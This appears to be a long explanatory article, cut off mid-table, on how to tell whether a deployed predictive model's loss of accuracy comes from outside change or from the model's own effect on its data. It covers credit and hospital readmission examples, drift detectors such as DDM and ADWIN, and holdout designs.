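# Telling whether a deployed model's accuracy falls because the world changed or because of the model itself

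## What drift is and how a model can cause it

A predictive model is a rule that estimates the outcome of a new case from known facts about it. Its developers fit the rule to past cases with known outcomes. A lender's model uses an applicant's income, debts and payment history to estimate the probability of default. A hospital's model uses a patient's record at discharge to estimate the chance of an unplanned return within 30 days. The input facts are the features, X, and the result being predicted is the outcome, Y. The model's parameters, θ, are the numbers that determine which score it gives to each set of features, so two versions of a model correspond to two values of θ.

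Many models lose accuracy after an organisation starts using them. The usual explanation is that the world has changed since the developers collected their data, for example through a recession or a new illness that changes who comes to hospital. The model may instead have changed the data. Lenders charge more, doctors intervene and applicants rearrange their finances in response to a model's scores, which alters later cases and outcomes. The right fix depends on the cause, which is rarely clear from ordinary performance records.

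### How a loss of accuracy comes to light

Staff can check a prediction only once its outcome is known, which takes 30 days for a readmission and often a year or more for a loan. They group cases by score and compare the predicted rate with the actual rate. If the model gives a band of borrowers a 10% risk and 10% of them default, it is well calibrated in that band. Hospitals often also track the positive predictive value, the share of patients flagged as high-risk who are readmitted.

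Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops*, describe the standard monitoring procedure, which comes from factory quality control. A running statistic summarises recent errors, and an alarm goes off when it crosses a preset limit. The alarm shows that errors have grown by more than chance would readily explain, but not the cause, so a quality team then looks for it.

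### What can drift

Drift is a change over time in the cases a model receives, in their outcomes, or in the relation between the two. *Concept Drift from a Causal Perspective* (Barboza, Barddal and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual formal definition. Let P_t(X, Y) be the joint distribution of features X and outcome Y at time t, meaning how often each combination occurs. Drift has happened if this distribution is different at some later time. Since P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X), any drift must be a change in the mix of cases, P(X), in the outcome rate for cases with given features, P(Y | X), or in both.

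Suppose half of a lender's applicants carry a 2% risk of default and half carry 10%, so the overall default rate is 6%. If the riskier group makes up 80% of applicants the next year, the overall rate rises to 8.4%. The mix of applicants, P(X), and the overall default rate, P(Y), have both changed, but a model that predicted 2% and 10% for the two groups is still right about both. A change in P(X) reduces accuracy when it brings in cases unlike any in the training data. Barboza and colleagues give the example of a car detector trained only on pictures from sunny days and then used in snow.

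A change in P(Y | X) makes the model's scores wrong. For example, the same dose of a drug has a weaker effect once a patient has built up resistance, and applicants with the same income and debts as last year's may default more often. Because P(Y) can shift when either P(X) or P(Y | X) changes, a rise in the overall default rate is weak evidence that the model has failed.

### Change through time and change through the model

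None of these definitions includes the source of the change. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021) represents one source, the model itself, with a distribution map, D(θ), which gives the distribution of the data that appear when the model with parameters θ is in use. The paper holds this map fixed over time, so deploying the same model always produces the same distribution. This simplifies the theory but excludes changes with outside causes, such as a recession.

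Adding a time index solves this. D_t(θ) is the distribution of data at time t when model θ is in use. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, study one particular form of it:

D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) · D(θ) + α_t · P_t

Here P_t is a part of the data that no model affects, and α_t, between 0 and 1, is its weight. At α_t = 0 the formula reduces to the original map of Perdomo and colleagues, and at α_t = 1 only outside change remains.

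Exogenous drift is change through t, meaning the data would have moved in the same way whatever model was in use. Self-caused drift is change through θ, meaning a different model, or no model, would have produced different data at the same moment. In this notation, the model's effect is immediate, but a lender might leave θ unchanged for three years while its prices slowly weaken borrowers' finances. Only t has changed in the notation, but the drift is still self-caused because another model would not have produced it.

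### How a model changes its own data

A model can cause drift most directly by changing the outcomes it predicts. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a bank's model gives an applicant a high risk of default, so the bank charges a high interest rate, and the extra cost makes default more likely. This is a self-fulfilling prediction. In hospitals, predictions tend to be self-defeating, because a high readmission score prompts a follow-up appointment that may keep the patient well. If 100 patients have a predicted risk of 40% and follow-up prevents half of the readmissions, 20 patients return. The model then appears to overstate the risk twofold, although 40 would have returned without the appointments.

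*The association between outpatient follow-up visits and all-cause non-elective 30-day readmissions*, a cohort study, strongly linked timely visits with lower readmission risk, especially for patients with high but not extreme scores. The study was observational, though, and patients who keep appointments may differ from those who do not. If the visits do prevent readmissions, a model that prompts them may look less accurate as a result. In *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025) point out that models tied to the most successful treatments may show the lowest accuracy after deployment.

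People can also change their features to get a better score. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes bank customers who alter their payment patterns because they know that a model rates them. According to the paper, this is harder to fix than the interest-rate problem, since a model could at least take the interest rate as an input. The effect on the data depends on whether the change is genuine, a distinction that *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) makes precise. If applicants really improve their finances, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) can stay the same. If they only look better on paper, both change. Suppose a band contains 100 borrowers who each have a 10% risk of default, and 25 applicants with a 40% risk learn to look the same on paper and join it. The band now has 20 expected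 defaults among 125 borrowers, or 16%, although no individual has become riskier.

The third way a model can cause drift is by changing which outcomes are recorded, even when the world stays the same. A bank that refuses a loan never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid. When outcomes exist only for cases that the decisions allowed to proceed, the data are said to have selective labels. *Hidden Tails* (Mansouri, 2026) uses 2012 data from the online lender LendingClub, which issued 53,367 loans out of 390,644 applications, so repayment is unknown for about 86% of applicants.

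D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes consulting for a microlending company that had a proposed lending model. Where the model was stricter than the human loan officers, D'Amour could check its decisions against repayment records, because the officers had made the loans. Where the model was more generous, there was no loan and so no repayment record to check. Measured accuracy therefore describes approved applicants, and *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research in which such figures systematically misrepresented accuracy for all applicants.

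More data of the same kind will not make up for the missing outcomes. In one of Mansouri's illustrations, outcomes are available for a quarter of a population, and half of those outcomes are ones. Without further assumptions, the true share of ones could be anything from 12.5% to 87.5%, however many records are collected. The deployed model also helps determine whose outcomes are available. If a lender loosens its cut-off, its recorded default rate will usually be higher the next year, even if every applicant's risk has stayed the same.

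Any of these routes can become a feedback loop, in which a prediction changes the world or the records and the changed data then shape later predictions. Balcarcel and colleagues give a hypothetical case from intensive care. A model predicts 9% survival for a transplant patient with severe lung failure. The hospital denies anyone below 10% a scarce life-support treatment that oxygenates the blood outside the body, and the patient dies without it. When developers refit the model on such deaths, its prediction for similar patients falls to 0%. A loop can also form without refitting. For instance, a high loan price can help cause a default, which goes onto the borrower's credit file and lowers their next score.

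### Names in other fields

Several fields came across these effects separately and named them separately.

| Term | Other names |
|---|---|
| Drift | concept drift, distribution shift |
| Change in P(X) alone | covariate shift, virtual drift |
| Exogenous drift | intrinsic drift, external shift |
| Self-caused drift | performative drift, endogenous shift, prediction-induced drift, algorithmic confounding |
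| Self-defeating prediction | self-negating loop, negative feedback loop, "victim of its own success" |
| Treatment prompted by a score that changes the outcome | confounding or interfering medical interventions |
| People changing their features to suit a model | strategic classification, adversarial feedback loop |
| Selective labels | verification bias, in diagnostic medicine |

Two of these vocabularies can mislead. Balcarcel and colleagues use "model drift" only for self-caused drift. Barboza and colleagues call drift "exogenous" when a variable with no causes inside their causal diagram changes, and "endogenous" when the effect of one variable on another changes. In their scheme, a recession that weakened the link between income and repayment would be endogenous drift, even though no model contributed to it.

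### Why one before-and-after comparison cannot identify the cause

Suppose a lender adopts a new model that also sets prices. In one score band, covering a fixed range of applicants' features, 10% of borrowers defaulted under the old model, and the new model also predicts 10%. A year later, the default rate in that band is 16%.

A recession could change the risk that a given credit score represents. FICO's *Credit Research*, from the company behind the main US credit score, followed mortgage holders in six metropolitan areas. Among those scoring under 580, the share with a mortgage written off within a year ranged from 10% to 25% across the six areas in 2006, and from 25% to 65% in 2008. The basic score contains no information about the economy, so the same score corresponded to a much higher risk in 2008.

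The lender's own prices could also cause drift. Adams, Barnes and colleagues (2025), in *A Note on Recent Dynamics of Consumer Delinquency Rates*, report that larger car loans and higher interest rates pushed monthly payments up by nearly 30% between 2020 and 2023, which contributed to more missed payments. That rise came from the wider market, but payments raised by a lender's model would be just as hard to meet.

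A little algebra shows what is missing. Let r_0(old) be the band's default rate last year under the old model, and r_1(new) the rate this year under the new one. Then:

r_1(new) − r_0(old) = [r_1(old) − r_0(old)] + [r_1(new) − r_1(old)]

The first bracket is the exogenous drift and the second is the self-caused drift. Both contain r_1(old), the rate that this year would have brought if the lender had kept the old model. Nobody observed it, because the lender did not keep the old model. Very different histories therefore fit the same two figures, as these invented cases show:

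| What happened | r_0(old) | r_1(old), unobserved | r_1(new) | Exogenous | Self-caused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recession only | 10% | 16% | 16% | +6 | 0 |
| Higher prices only | 10% | 10% | 16% | 0 | +6 |
| Some of each | 10% | 13% | 16% | +3 | +3 |
| Deep recession, softened by help that the scores prompted | 10% | 19% | 16% | +9 | −3 |

In the last row, the new model has done some good, but a reviewer who looked only at the rise from 10% to 16% might scrap it. A larger sample would estimate both percentages more precisely but would not fill in the middle column. Automatic drift detectors have the same limitation. Gower-Winter, Krempl and colleagues (2024) observe in *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* that conventional detectors cannot separate model-induced drift from other drift.

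Even the milder conclusion that borrowers have become riskier may be mistaken. *The Effects of Credit Score Migration* (Driscoll, Flagg and colleagues, 2024) examined US car loans to subprime borrowers, those with credit scores below 620. The share of balances at least 30 days overdue rose from about 12% at the end of 2019 to 15.2% in the third quarter of 2023. But many people's scores had risen out of the subprime range during the pandemic, leaving a smaller group of weaker borrowers. When Driscoll and colleagues held each borrower's score at its 2019 level, the 2023 rate was 10.4%. They warn against treating this as the "true" rate, but the difference shows how much a change in a score band's membership can alter its overdue rate.

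The cause matters because the standard remedy, refitting the model on recent data, works much better for some causes than for others. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) describes a calculator for the risk of nausea and vomiting after surgery. An unchanged version set off an alarm during the COVID-19 pandemic, while a continually refitted version adapted and stayed well calibrated. Refitting the readmission model could do harm, because the recent records show few returns among high-risk patients as a result of their follow-up appointments. A model fitted to those records without accounting for the appointments would score such patients as low-risk, and the hospital might stop offering the care that kept them well. If a lender's own prices raised defaults, a refitted model would predict the higher risk, which the lender could use to justify raising prices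 again.

The two kinds of drift usually occur together, and Lee and Zrnic start from this observation. Seasons, policy and markets keep changing while the model has its own effect. For the lender, the sensible question is how many of the six points each cause accounts for, and any method that answers it needs a stand-in for r_1(old).

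## First checks on the monitoring data

Monitoring records rarely contain a proxy for r_1(old), the rate that would have occurred this year under the old model. An operator can still use them to rule out some explanations and choose where to look next, without changing how the organisation uses the model. Four checks are worth making, in the order below. The first is of the records themselves, because a fault in them would distort the later checks.

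### Check 1: Do the records still mean the same thing?

An accuracy figure depends on both the predictions and the recorded outcomes. The operator should confirm that staff still record outcomes for the same kinds of case, define them the same way and wait just as long before counting them.

The delay before outcomes are known can by itself create a false trend. Suppose a lender counts a loan as a default if it goes bad within a year, and half of these defaults happen in the first six months. A group of loans with a true default rate of 10% will show only 5% if the lender checks at six months. The recent loans will then seem safer than older ones, and the model will appear to overstate their risk. Comparing all groups at the same age removes the problem.

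The set of scored cases can change too. Feng and colleagues list several ways this could happen to a readmission model. Doctors might consult it only for difficult patients, or at a point in the hospital stay that its developers did not intend. Patients might join or leave a hospital because of how well the model performs there. The effect can be large. If a model is wrong on 5% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, its error rate is 12.5% when the two are equally common. If doctors start to consult it mainly about hard cases, and these come to make up 80% of the total, the error rate rises to 17%, although neither the patients nor the model has changed.

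Depending on how the outcome is defined, the model's own predictions can also influence it. Feng and colleagues also list the possibility that hospitals may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient whom the model earlier rated as high-risk. The prediction then partly determines the outcome, which makes the model look better than it is. Fraud systems that count blocked payments as fraud have a similar problem, which a later section covers.

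The operator also needs to check the input feeds. If a credit bureau recodes a field or a laboratory starts reporting in different units, the model will treat the new values as if they had the old meaning. For each feature, the operator can compare the share of missing values, the range and the most common values before and after accuracy fell.

If accuracy recovers when the operator recalculates it with the old definition or a corrected feed, the problem was in the records. The model may still have caused that problem. A credit bureau would recode a field whatever model a lender used, but doctors who consult a model only about hard cases are reacting to the model. If the records are sound, the operator can rule out record-keeping as the cause, but outside change and the model both remain possible.

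### Check 2: What else changed at the same time?

The next step is to put the accuracy figures on a timeline with two sets of dates. The first covers the organisation's own actions, such as model releases, changes to the score at which it refuses a loan, and new pricing rules. The second covers outside events, such as recessions, new laws and epidemics. Each case belongs at the date of the decision, because a default that a lender hears about in December may come from a loan made in January, before the release suspected of causing the fall in accuracy.

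Timing can be very misleading, as this invented example shows. On 1 April a lender starts using a new model that also sets prices, but only for loans it sells online. A recession begins the same month. In one score band, the model predicts that 4% of borrowers will miss their first payment. The lender makes about 10,000 online loans a month in this band, so chance would typically move the monthly rate of missed first payments by only about 0.2 percentage points.

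| Month of loan | Missed first payment, online loans | Broker loans, if the recession is the cause | Broker loans, if the new model is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 4.1% | 4.0% | 4.0% |
| February | 3.9% | 4.1% | 4.1% |
| March | 4.0% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| April (new model online, recession begins) | 5.2% | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| May | 5.9% | 5.8% | 3.9% |
| June | 6.0% | 6.2% | 4.1% |

In the online column, the rate averages 4.0% in the three months before the release and 5.7% in the three months after it. Based on this column alone, the timing suggests that the model caused the rise, though the recession could have produced the same numbers.

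The most useful extra figure is the rate in the same months among similar borrowers whose loans the new model did not price. Suppose the lender also sells through brokers, who keep the old model until July. The last two columns give the broker rates expected under each explanation. If the broker rate also rises to an average of 5.7%, the recession is enough to explain the change. If it stays at 4.0%, the new model is the more likely cause. An average of 5.0% would suggest that the recession accounts for 1.0 of the 1.7 points. These conclusions assume that the recession affects broker customers as much as online ones, and that people refused online do not then go to a broker. The next section covers such comparisons and their assumptions.

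An outside event and a change to the model may coincide because the event prompted the change. Rising losses, for instance, are a good reason to replace a model or tighten a cut-off, and that change may later look like the cause of the fall in accuracy.

The shape of the change is also weak evidence of its cause. The survey *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (Khan and Sadaoui, 2026) distinguishes sudden drift, such as the change in consumer behaviour at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, from gradual drift, such as the slow wear of machinery. A new law can take effect overnight, while high loan prices may take years to weaken borrowers' finances, so neither a sudden change on the model's release date nor a slow decline is enough to identify the cause. Some drift recurs with the seasons, so the operator should compare each month with the same month a year earlier.

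### Check 3: Are the errors concentrated where the prediction led to action?

If a model changes outcomes by prompting people to act, its errors should appear mainly among the cases they acted on. An outside change should usually affect the other cases too. The operator can therefore compare errors in cases that received an intervention, such as a follow-up appointment or a higher price, with errors in cases that did not.

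Treated and untreated patients have to be compared within each score band, because hospitals give most appointments to patients with high scores, and an overall comparison would mostly compare high scores with low ones. The comparison also needs figures from before the release, because a model may have been badly calibrated for some groups from the start. These figures have to be separate for each group, since errors can rise in one group and fall in another without changing the overall average.

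Untreated patients are an appealing group for detecting changes outside the model, because no appointment altered their outcomes. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* gives two conditions, either of which makes them valid for this purpose. Both conditions require each patient's outcome to be independent of earlier patients' data, given the score. For a model that keeps learning, this means using separate cases for updating and monitoring.

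Under the first condition, doctors' decisions among patients with the same score are unrelated to how those patients would fare without treatment. The untreated patients then represent everyone with that score. The second condition allows doctors to pick out the sicker patients, as long as the resulting bias stays constant. Let R_t(q) be the readmission rate at time t that all patients with score q would have without treatment, and U_t(q) the rate among those who really go untreated. The condition is

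R_t(q) − U_t(q) = h(q)

where h(q) may differ between scores but not over time. The bias then cancels when the operator compares two dates, so U_t(q) − U_1(q) equals R_t(q) − R_1(q). If the rate among untreated patients rises from 30% to 36%, the underlying risk has also risen by six points, even though 30% was never the right level for the whole group.

A change in how doctors use the model can break both conditions. Suppose 100 patients have the same score, but 50 have a 50% risk of readmission and 50 have a 30% risk, and there are 50 appointments to give out. At first the doctors use their own judgement and choose the higher-risk patients, so 30% of the untreated patients return. Later they trust the score and hand out appointments in order of discharge. The untreated group is now an even mix, and 40% of it returns. An operator who used this group's readmission rate to measure outside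 change would report a rise of ten points, although no patient had become any riskier. Such shifts in trust occur in practice. The same paper describes an early-warning system for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, where clinicians' willingness to engage with an alert depended on their earlier experience of the alerts.

The check fails altogether if every patient with a high score gets an appointment, because that leaves no untreated patients to examine.

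Even a clear difference in errors between people who were acted on and people who weren't could have either cause. Errors may concentrate among treated patients because a new drug has made follow-up visits more effective, which would have happened under any model. A recession may hurt most the borrowers who already pay the highest interest rates. A model can also cause errors among people nobody acted on. Flagged patients may fill up a clinic, so that unflagged patients wait longer. Applicants who learn to look safer on paper will raise the default rate in a low-risk band, even if the lender treats people in that band the same as before.

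### Check 4: Did X move, or Y given X?

The last check separates a change in the mix of cases, P(X), from a change in outcomes for cases with the same features, P(Y | X). Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods* that one can detect a change in P(X) without outcomes, but usually needs them to detect a change in P(Y | X). A lender can therefore check this month's applicants for a change in P(X) at once, but may wait a year for the outcomes needed to check P(Y | X).

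To check whether X has changed, the operator can compare each feature's distribution before and after the fall in accuracy. A change in how features combine may not appear in any single feature. D3, a detector in Khan and Sadaoui's survey, looks for such changes by training a classifier to tell old cases from new ones. If the classifier succeeds, the two sets must differ. To check whether Y given X has changed, the operator compares outcome rates among old and new cases with closely matching features.

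Knowing whether the inputs (X) or the outcomes for given inputs (Y given X) have changed does not identify the cause. For a lender, X may change because a recession brings in different applicants, or because applicants rearrange their finances to suit the model. Y given X may change because borrowers have lost income that the application form does not record, or because the lender's prices have become harder to meet.

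Barboza and colleagues tested a finer classification in their 2026 paper on the causal types of drift. Their generator, CaDrift, produces artificial data from a causal diagram, using an equation to compute each variable from its direct causes plus random noise. Drift is a change to one part of this system, and its type depends on which part changes. Their labels "exogenous" and "endogenous" do not refer to whether a model caused the drift.

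The experiment used three diagrams. For each diagram and type of drift, Barboza and colleagues averaged the results over ten streams of 20,000 cases, with a new drift every 2,000 cases. They slid a window of 200 cases along each stream and measured the distance between the features in the window and the features at the start. They also fitted a simple model of Y given X to the window and measured its disagreement with the same kind of model fitted at the start. Finally, they tracked the accuracy of a decision tree that predicted each case and then learned from it.

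| What changes in the simulated system | Their name for it | Features | Estimated Y given X | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A variable with no causes in the diagram | exogenous drift | move | moves | low to moderate |
| How a feature depends on its causes | endogenous drift | move | moves | moderate to high |
| A shared cause of a feature and the outcome | confounder drift | move | moves | moderate |
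| How the outcome depends on its causes | target drift | stay the same | moves | moderate to high |
| Which variables affect which | structural drift | vary | varies | varies |

Only target drift has a clearly distinct pattern, and three of the other types move both measurements. In the first row, the estimate of Y given X moved even though every causal relation in the system stayed the same. This is probably because the simple model only approximates the true relation, and the approximation changes when the cases have different values of X. A measured shift in Y given X therefore doesn't prove that the relation itself has changed.

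Accuracy can also stay stable when the world has changed. In one of the three diagrams, some features were consequences of the outcome. A lender's data would have such a feature if it included a collections code that staff enter after a missed payment. When this diagram used linear equations, target drift caused no substantial loss of accuracy, because the decision tree could predict the outcome from its consequences. Cutting the link from the outcome to one of these features made accuracy fall sharply.

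Barboza and colleagues also combined target drift with each of the other types. The separate patterns mostly remained, but they describe identifying the individual sources as a harder, unsolved problem. They add that distinct patterns do not guarantee that the changed mechanism can be identified from observations alone, especially when a common cause is unrecorded. For example, if the records omit severity of illness and a hospital starts to receive sicker patients, the observed link between a treatment and recovery will change even though the treatment works as well as before.

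These experiments also leave a gap for deployed models, because the drifts were random changes that the researchers made to the system, and no prediction influenced the data. If price were not among the features, the scheme would class a lender's own price rise as target drift, just as it would a recession that raised defaults among borrowers with the same features.

### What a drift alarm measures

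Many organisations automate part of this work with a drift detector, which raises the kind of alarm described earlier. Two of the best-known detectors, DDM and ADWIN, usually monitor the model's errors, with each prediction recorded as 1 if it was wrong and 0 if it was right.

DDM, the drift detection method, comes from Gama, Medas and colleagues, in *Learning with Drift Detection*. It works as follows:

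1. After each case i, DDM updates the error rate p_i over all cases so far and its standard deviation, s_i = √(p_i(1 − p_i)/i).
2. It keeps the values of p and s from the moment when p_i + s_i was lowest, and calls them p_min and s_min.
3. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 2·s_min, DDM issues a warning and begins to store cases.
4. If p_i + s_i reaches p_min + 3·s_min, it declares drift, and a new model learns from the cases since the warning. If the error rate drops back first, DDM treats the warning as a false alarm.

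For example, if a model has a 10% error rate after 1,000 cases, s is about 0.95 points, so the warning level is 11.9% and the drift level is 12.8%. If the error rate on new cases jumps to 16%, DDM will typically give a warning after about 200 more cases and signal drift after about 500. The delay occurs because p_i is averaged over all the old cases as well as the new ones.

Gama and colleagues tried the drift detection method (DDM) on 45,312 half-hourly records from an Australian electricity market. A decision tree misclassified 18.7% of the final day's cases when trained on all the data, and 10.4% when trained on the period DDM chose. DDM raised no alarm on census data from a single point in time, which should contain no drift.

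ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, needs no stored minimum. It keeps a window W of recent results, splits it into an older and a newer part, and compares the two average error rates. In Khan and Sadaoui's account, it signals drift when the difference is larger than

ε = √( (1/(2m)) · ln(4|W|/δ) )

|W| is the number of results in the window, and m is the harmonic mean of the lengths of the two parts, an average that depends more on the shorter part. δ controls how readily ADWIN raises false alarms. After an alarm, ADWIN drops the older results, so the window shrinks when the data change and grows while they are stable.

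The size of the rise that the test can detect depends heavily on the amount of data. With δ at 0.01 and 5,000 results in each part, ε is below six percentage points, so a rise in the error rate from 10% to 16% sets off the alarm. With only 500 results in each part, ε is above ten points, and the same rise doesn't set it off.

Both detectors receive only a string of ones and zeros. If a recession and a lender's own prices would each raise a model's error rate from 10% to 16% at the same moment, the resulting strings would be statistically identical, and any detector that reads nothing else would be equally likely to raise an alarm in either case. An alarm is therefore good evidence that errors have become more frequent, but it doesn't show why. Gower-Winter and colleagues designed a different detector, CheckerBoard, to overcome this by varying the predictions themselves, as a later section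 explains.

Researchers' tests of detectors also ignore the cause. Cerqueira and colleagues compared 14 detectors on seven real datasets. They shuffled each dataset to remove any existing drift, then inserted changes at known points. They counted an alarm as correct if it came within a set window around the change, whatever the change was.

A detector's result also depends on the model it monitors. *Yet Another Concept Drift Benchmark?* (Iovine, Ziffer and Della Valle, 2026) ran the same detectors on one simulated stream while three different models made the predictions. One detector, DDM, missed 70% of the drifts when it monitored a simple probabilistic classifier, 40% with a decision tree and 80% with a decision tree that adapts to change. If a detector reports no drift, the choice of model may be the reason.

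### When the model adapts before the alarm

Some models learn from every new case as soon as its outcome arrives. This can keep them accurate after a change, but it also removes the errors that a detector needs. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (Minato, Popineau and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem with an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees that vote on each prediction. Every tree keeps learning and has its own ADWIN detector, and the forest replaces any tree whose detector finds a change.

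Many external detectors add up evidence over time. The version that Minato and colleagues analysed keeps a running sum. For each case, it adds the error (1 or 0) and subtracts the normal error rate and a small tolerance, never letting the sum fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold. If the threshold is 25, the tolerance is 0.01 and the error rate jumps by 30 percentage points, the sum grows by about 0.29 per case and takes about 86 cases to reach 25. If the model recovers after 60 cases, the sum peaks near 17 and then falls without raising an alarm.

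Minato and colleagues tested this on simulated financial data with 1,080 known drifts. The Page-Hinkley test, a cumulative detector, found 932 of them when it monitored a single decision tree without an internal drift detector, and none when it monitored the adaptive forest. A variant of DDM found 882 with the tree and none with the forest. The researchers expect DDM itself to have the same weakness, since it also accumulates evidence, but they left it out of this test because it raised too many false alarms with either model.

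To find out what removed the signal, the researchers replayed other simulated streams with parts of the adaptation switched off. Ordinary learning in the existing trees accounted for 98.6% of the reduction in error from adaptation, and the first replacement of a tree for only 0.71%. Replacement still affected detection because the remaining signal was so close to the detector's threshold. In one setting, the detector found none of 100 drifts with the normal forest and 49 when the researchers blocked all replacements.

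Larger drifts could be harder to detect than moderate ones because the forest adapted to them faster. With a threshold of 25, the cumulative detector missed 8% of drifts that raised the error rate by about 33 percentage points and 96% of those that raised it by 50.

ADWIN mostly avoided the problem because it compares averages and does not need a long run of errors. It found 1,063 of the 1,080 drifts with the adaptive forest. But this advantage depended on how often it tested for drift. In a common software library, the external ADWIN tests only at every 32nd case by default, while the detectors inside the forest test at every case. With those settings, ADWIN missed more than half of the largest drifts in another simulation.

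On noisy data, adaptation instead caused false alarms. The forest sometimes replaced trees unnecessarily, and each untrained replacement produced a burst of errors. In one stream from INSECTS, a standard benchmark, the Page-Hinkley test raised 86 alarms for one real change when it monitored the forest, compared with seven when it monitored the single tree. An operator trying to match those alarms to outside events in Check 2 would be looking for causes of changes that the forest itself had created.

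These results come mainly from abrupt changes, in a setting where each outcome arrives before the next prediction. Three streams of bank account fraud data could not show the effect because their error rates had almost no jump. A credit model adapts far more slowly because its outcomes take a year to arrive. A slower version of the problem is still plausible wherever an organisation refits its model more often than it reviews the errors. The nausea calculator described earlier is an example, since only the unchanged version set off an alarm during the pandemic.

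Drift is easier to detect from the errors of a model that does not adapt. When Minato and colleagues replaced the adaptive forest with one that had no internal detectors, the Page-Hinkley test found 913 of the 1,080 drifts, but accuracy was about 24 points lower after the largest shift in their simulations. An organisation could avoid that loss by letting the adaptive model make the decisions while a frozen copy scores the same cases for monitoring only. The frozen copy's errors would still reflect data that the adaptive model had helped to produce.

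Continuous learning also makes Check 2 harder. The model's parameters, θ, change with every outcome, so the operator can't compare the periods before and after a release. To get a timeline back, the operator can save a dated copy of the model at regular intervals and record how much its scores have moved since the last copy.

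## Estimating the model's own effect from comparison groups and records

When the records are sound, monitoring data usually leave two possible causes, outside change and the model itself. To tell them apart, an operator needs to estimate r_1(old), the outcome rate that would have occurred this year under the old model. The most direct source for this estimate is a group of cases that the new model did not handle. Sometimes stored records of the new model's predictions are enough.

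### The two parts of a change in loss

Suppose a lender replaced model θ0 with model θ1 between dates t0 and t1. A loss function measures how far predictions are from outcomes. A common choice is the squared difference between the predicted probability of default and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for a repaid loan. Let L(θ1, D) be the new model's average loss on data with distribution D.

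Before the launch, the lender tested θ1 on data that had appeared while θ0 was in use, D_t0(θ0). Its data now come from D_t1(θ1). The change in loss is the sum of two parts:

Self-caused part = L(θ1, D_t1(θ1)) − L(θ1, D_t1(θ0))

Exogenous part = L(θ1, D_t1(θ0)) − L(θ1, D_t0(θ0))

The self-caused part is found by comparing the data that two models produce at the same date, and the exogenous part by comparing two dates under the old model. Both use θ1's predictions, so only the data differ. Lee and Zrnic call a loss such as L(θ1, D_t1(θ0)), where the model under evaluation is not the one in use, "decoupled performative risk". Like r_1(old), that loss cannot be observed where θ1 is in use, so the lender has to estimate it.

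Within one score band, estimating the default rate is enough to calculate the average loss. If the model predicts 10% for everyone in the band, the squared error is 0.81 for each default and 0.01 for each repaid loan, so the average loss is 0.01 + 0.80 × the default rate. If the default rate rises from 10% to 16%, the loss rises from 0.090 to 0.138. However the six-point rise is split between changes in the world and the model's own effect, the increase in loss splits in the same proportions.

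The split can depend on the order of comparison. In this invented example, the new model's higher prices do more damage in a recession, when borrowers have less money to spare:

| Default rate in the band | Old model in use | New model in use |
|---|---|---|
| Last year | 10% | 12% |
| This year, in a recession | 12% | 16% |

The formulas above move down the table from 10% to 12% and then across to 16%, which makes two points exogenous and four self-caused. Going across first makes two points self-caused and four exogenous. Both answers are arithmetically correct, because two of the six points arise only when the recession and the new prices coincide.

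*Why did the distribution change?* (2021) handles the same difficulty with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be changed. Here the rule would give three points to each cause. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) applies it to changes in a model's performance. The contributions add up to the total change, and a part of the system that did not shift receives zero. Both papers divide the change among the mechanisms in a causal diagram, such as the way income affects repayment. An operator would still have to find out whether the model had altered a given mechanism.

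Averaging also requires a second unobserved quantity, the rate that the new model would have produced last year (top right of the table). A lender that wants to know how much lower its default rate would be today if it had kept the old model can use the original order. In Lee and Zrnic's mixture formula, the order makes no difference as long as α_t, the weight of the outside component P_t, stays constant, because P_t then cancels out of the self-caused part at either date.

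### Holdout groups

A lender can keep a random 5% of applicants on the old model while the new one handles the rest. This year's default rate in the holdout group is a direct estimate of r_1(old). Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, even in ways the lender does not record, and both groups go through the same recession.

*Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) describes a medical version. A hospital randomly assigns patients to a holdout set or an intervention set, and doctors receive risk scores only for patients in the intervention set. Holdout patients can get all the same treatments, so a difference in outcomes measures the effect of giving doctors the score. The hospital also updates the model on holdout patients alone, so that the model continues to predict risk under ordinary care.

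This design compares a model with no model. If the hospital already used an older score, withholding all scores from the holdout group would measure the effect of having any score at all. To estimate D_t1(θ0), the hospital would have to keep the holdout group on the older score.

*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) points out that a small holdout makes the updated model less accurate, while a large one denies more people the benefit of the scores. A small holdout also makes it harder to separate the causes of a decline in accuracy. If 500 borrowers in a band form the holdout and 12% default, the 95% margin of error is about 2.8 percentage points, too wide to tell a two-point exogenous rise from none. With 2,000 borrowers, it is about 1.4 points.

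*Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* requires the hospital to create the holdout group deliberately, rather than use patients who received a score but no treatment. A change in doctors' habits can make those patients a misleading comparison group, as Check 3 showed.

A model can affect the holdout group even when that group is chosen at random. Doctors who see scores for most of their patients may start to treat the others differently, and flagged patients may take up appointments that holdout patients would have had. In either case, the holdout group no longer shows what would have happened without the new model.

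Frequent updates are another problem, since a trial directly tests only the models in it. *Just Trial Once* (2025) works out how far an earlier randomised trial can support conclusions about a later model. Its main assumption is that, for a given action, better model performance never worsens patients' outcomes. That could fail if doctors trusted a more accurate model enough to stop checking for its mistakes.

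### Staggered rollouts

Organisations often introduce a model at one site after another, and the sites still waiting can serve as a comparison group. If the order isn't random, early and late sites may differ from the start. The operator therefore compares how much each group changed, which economists call difference-in-differences.

| Default rate in one score band | Last year | This year | Change |
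|---|---|---|---|
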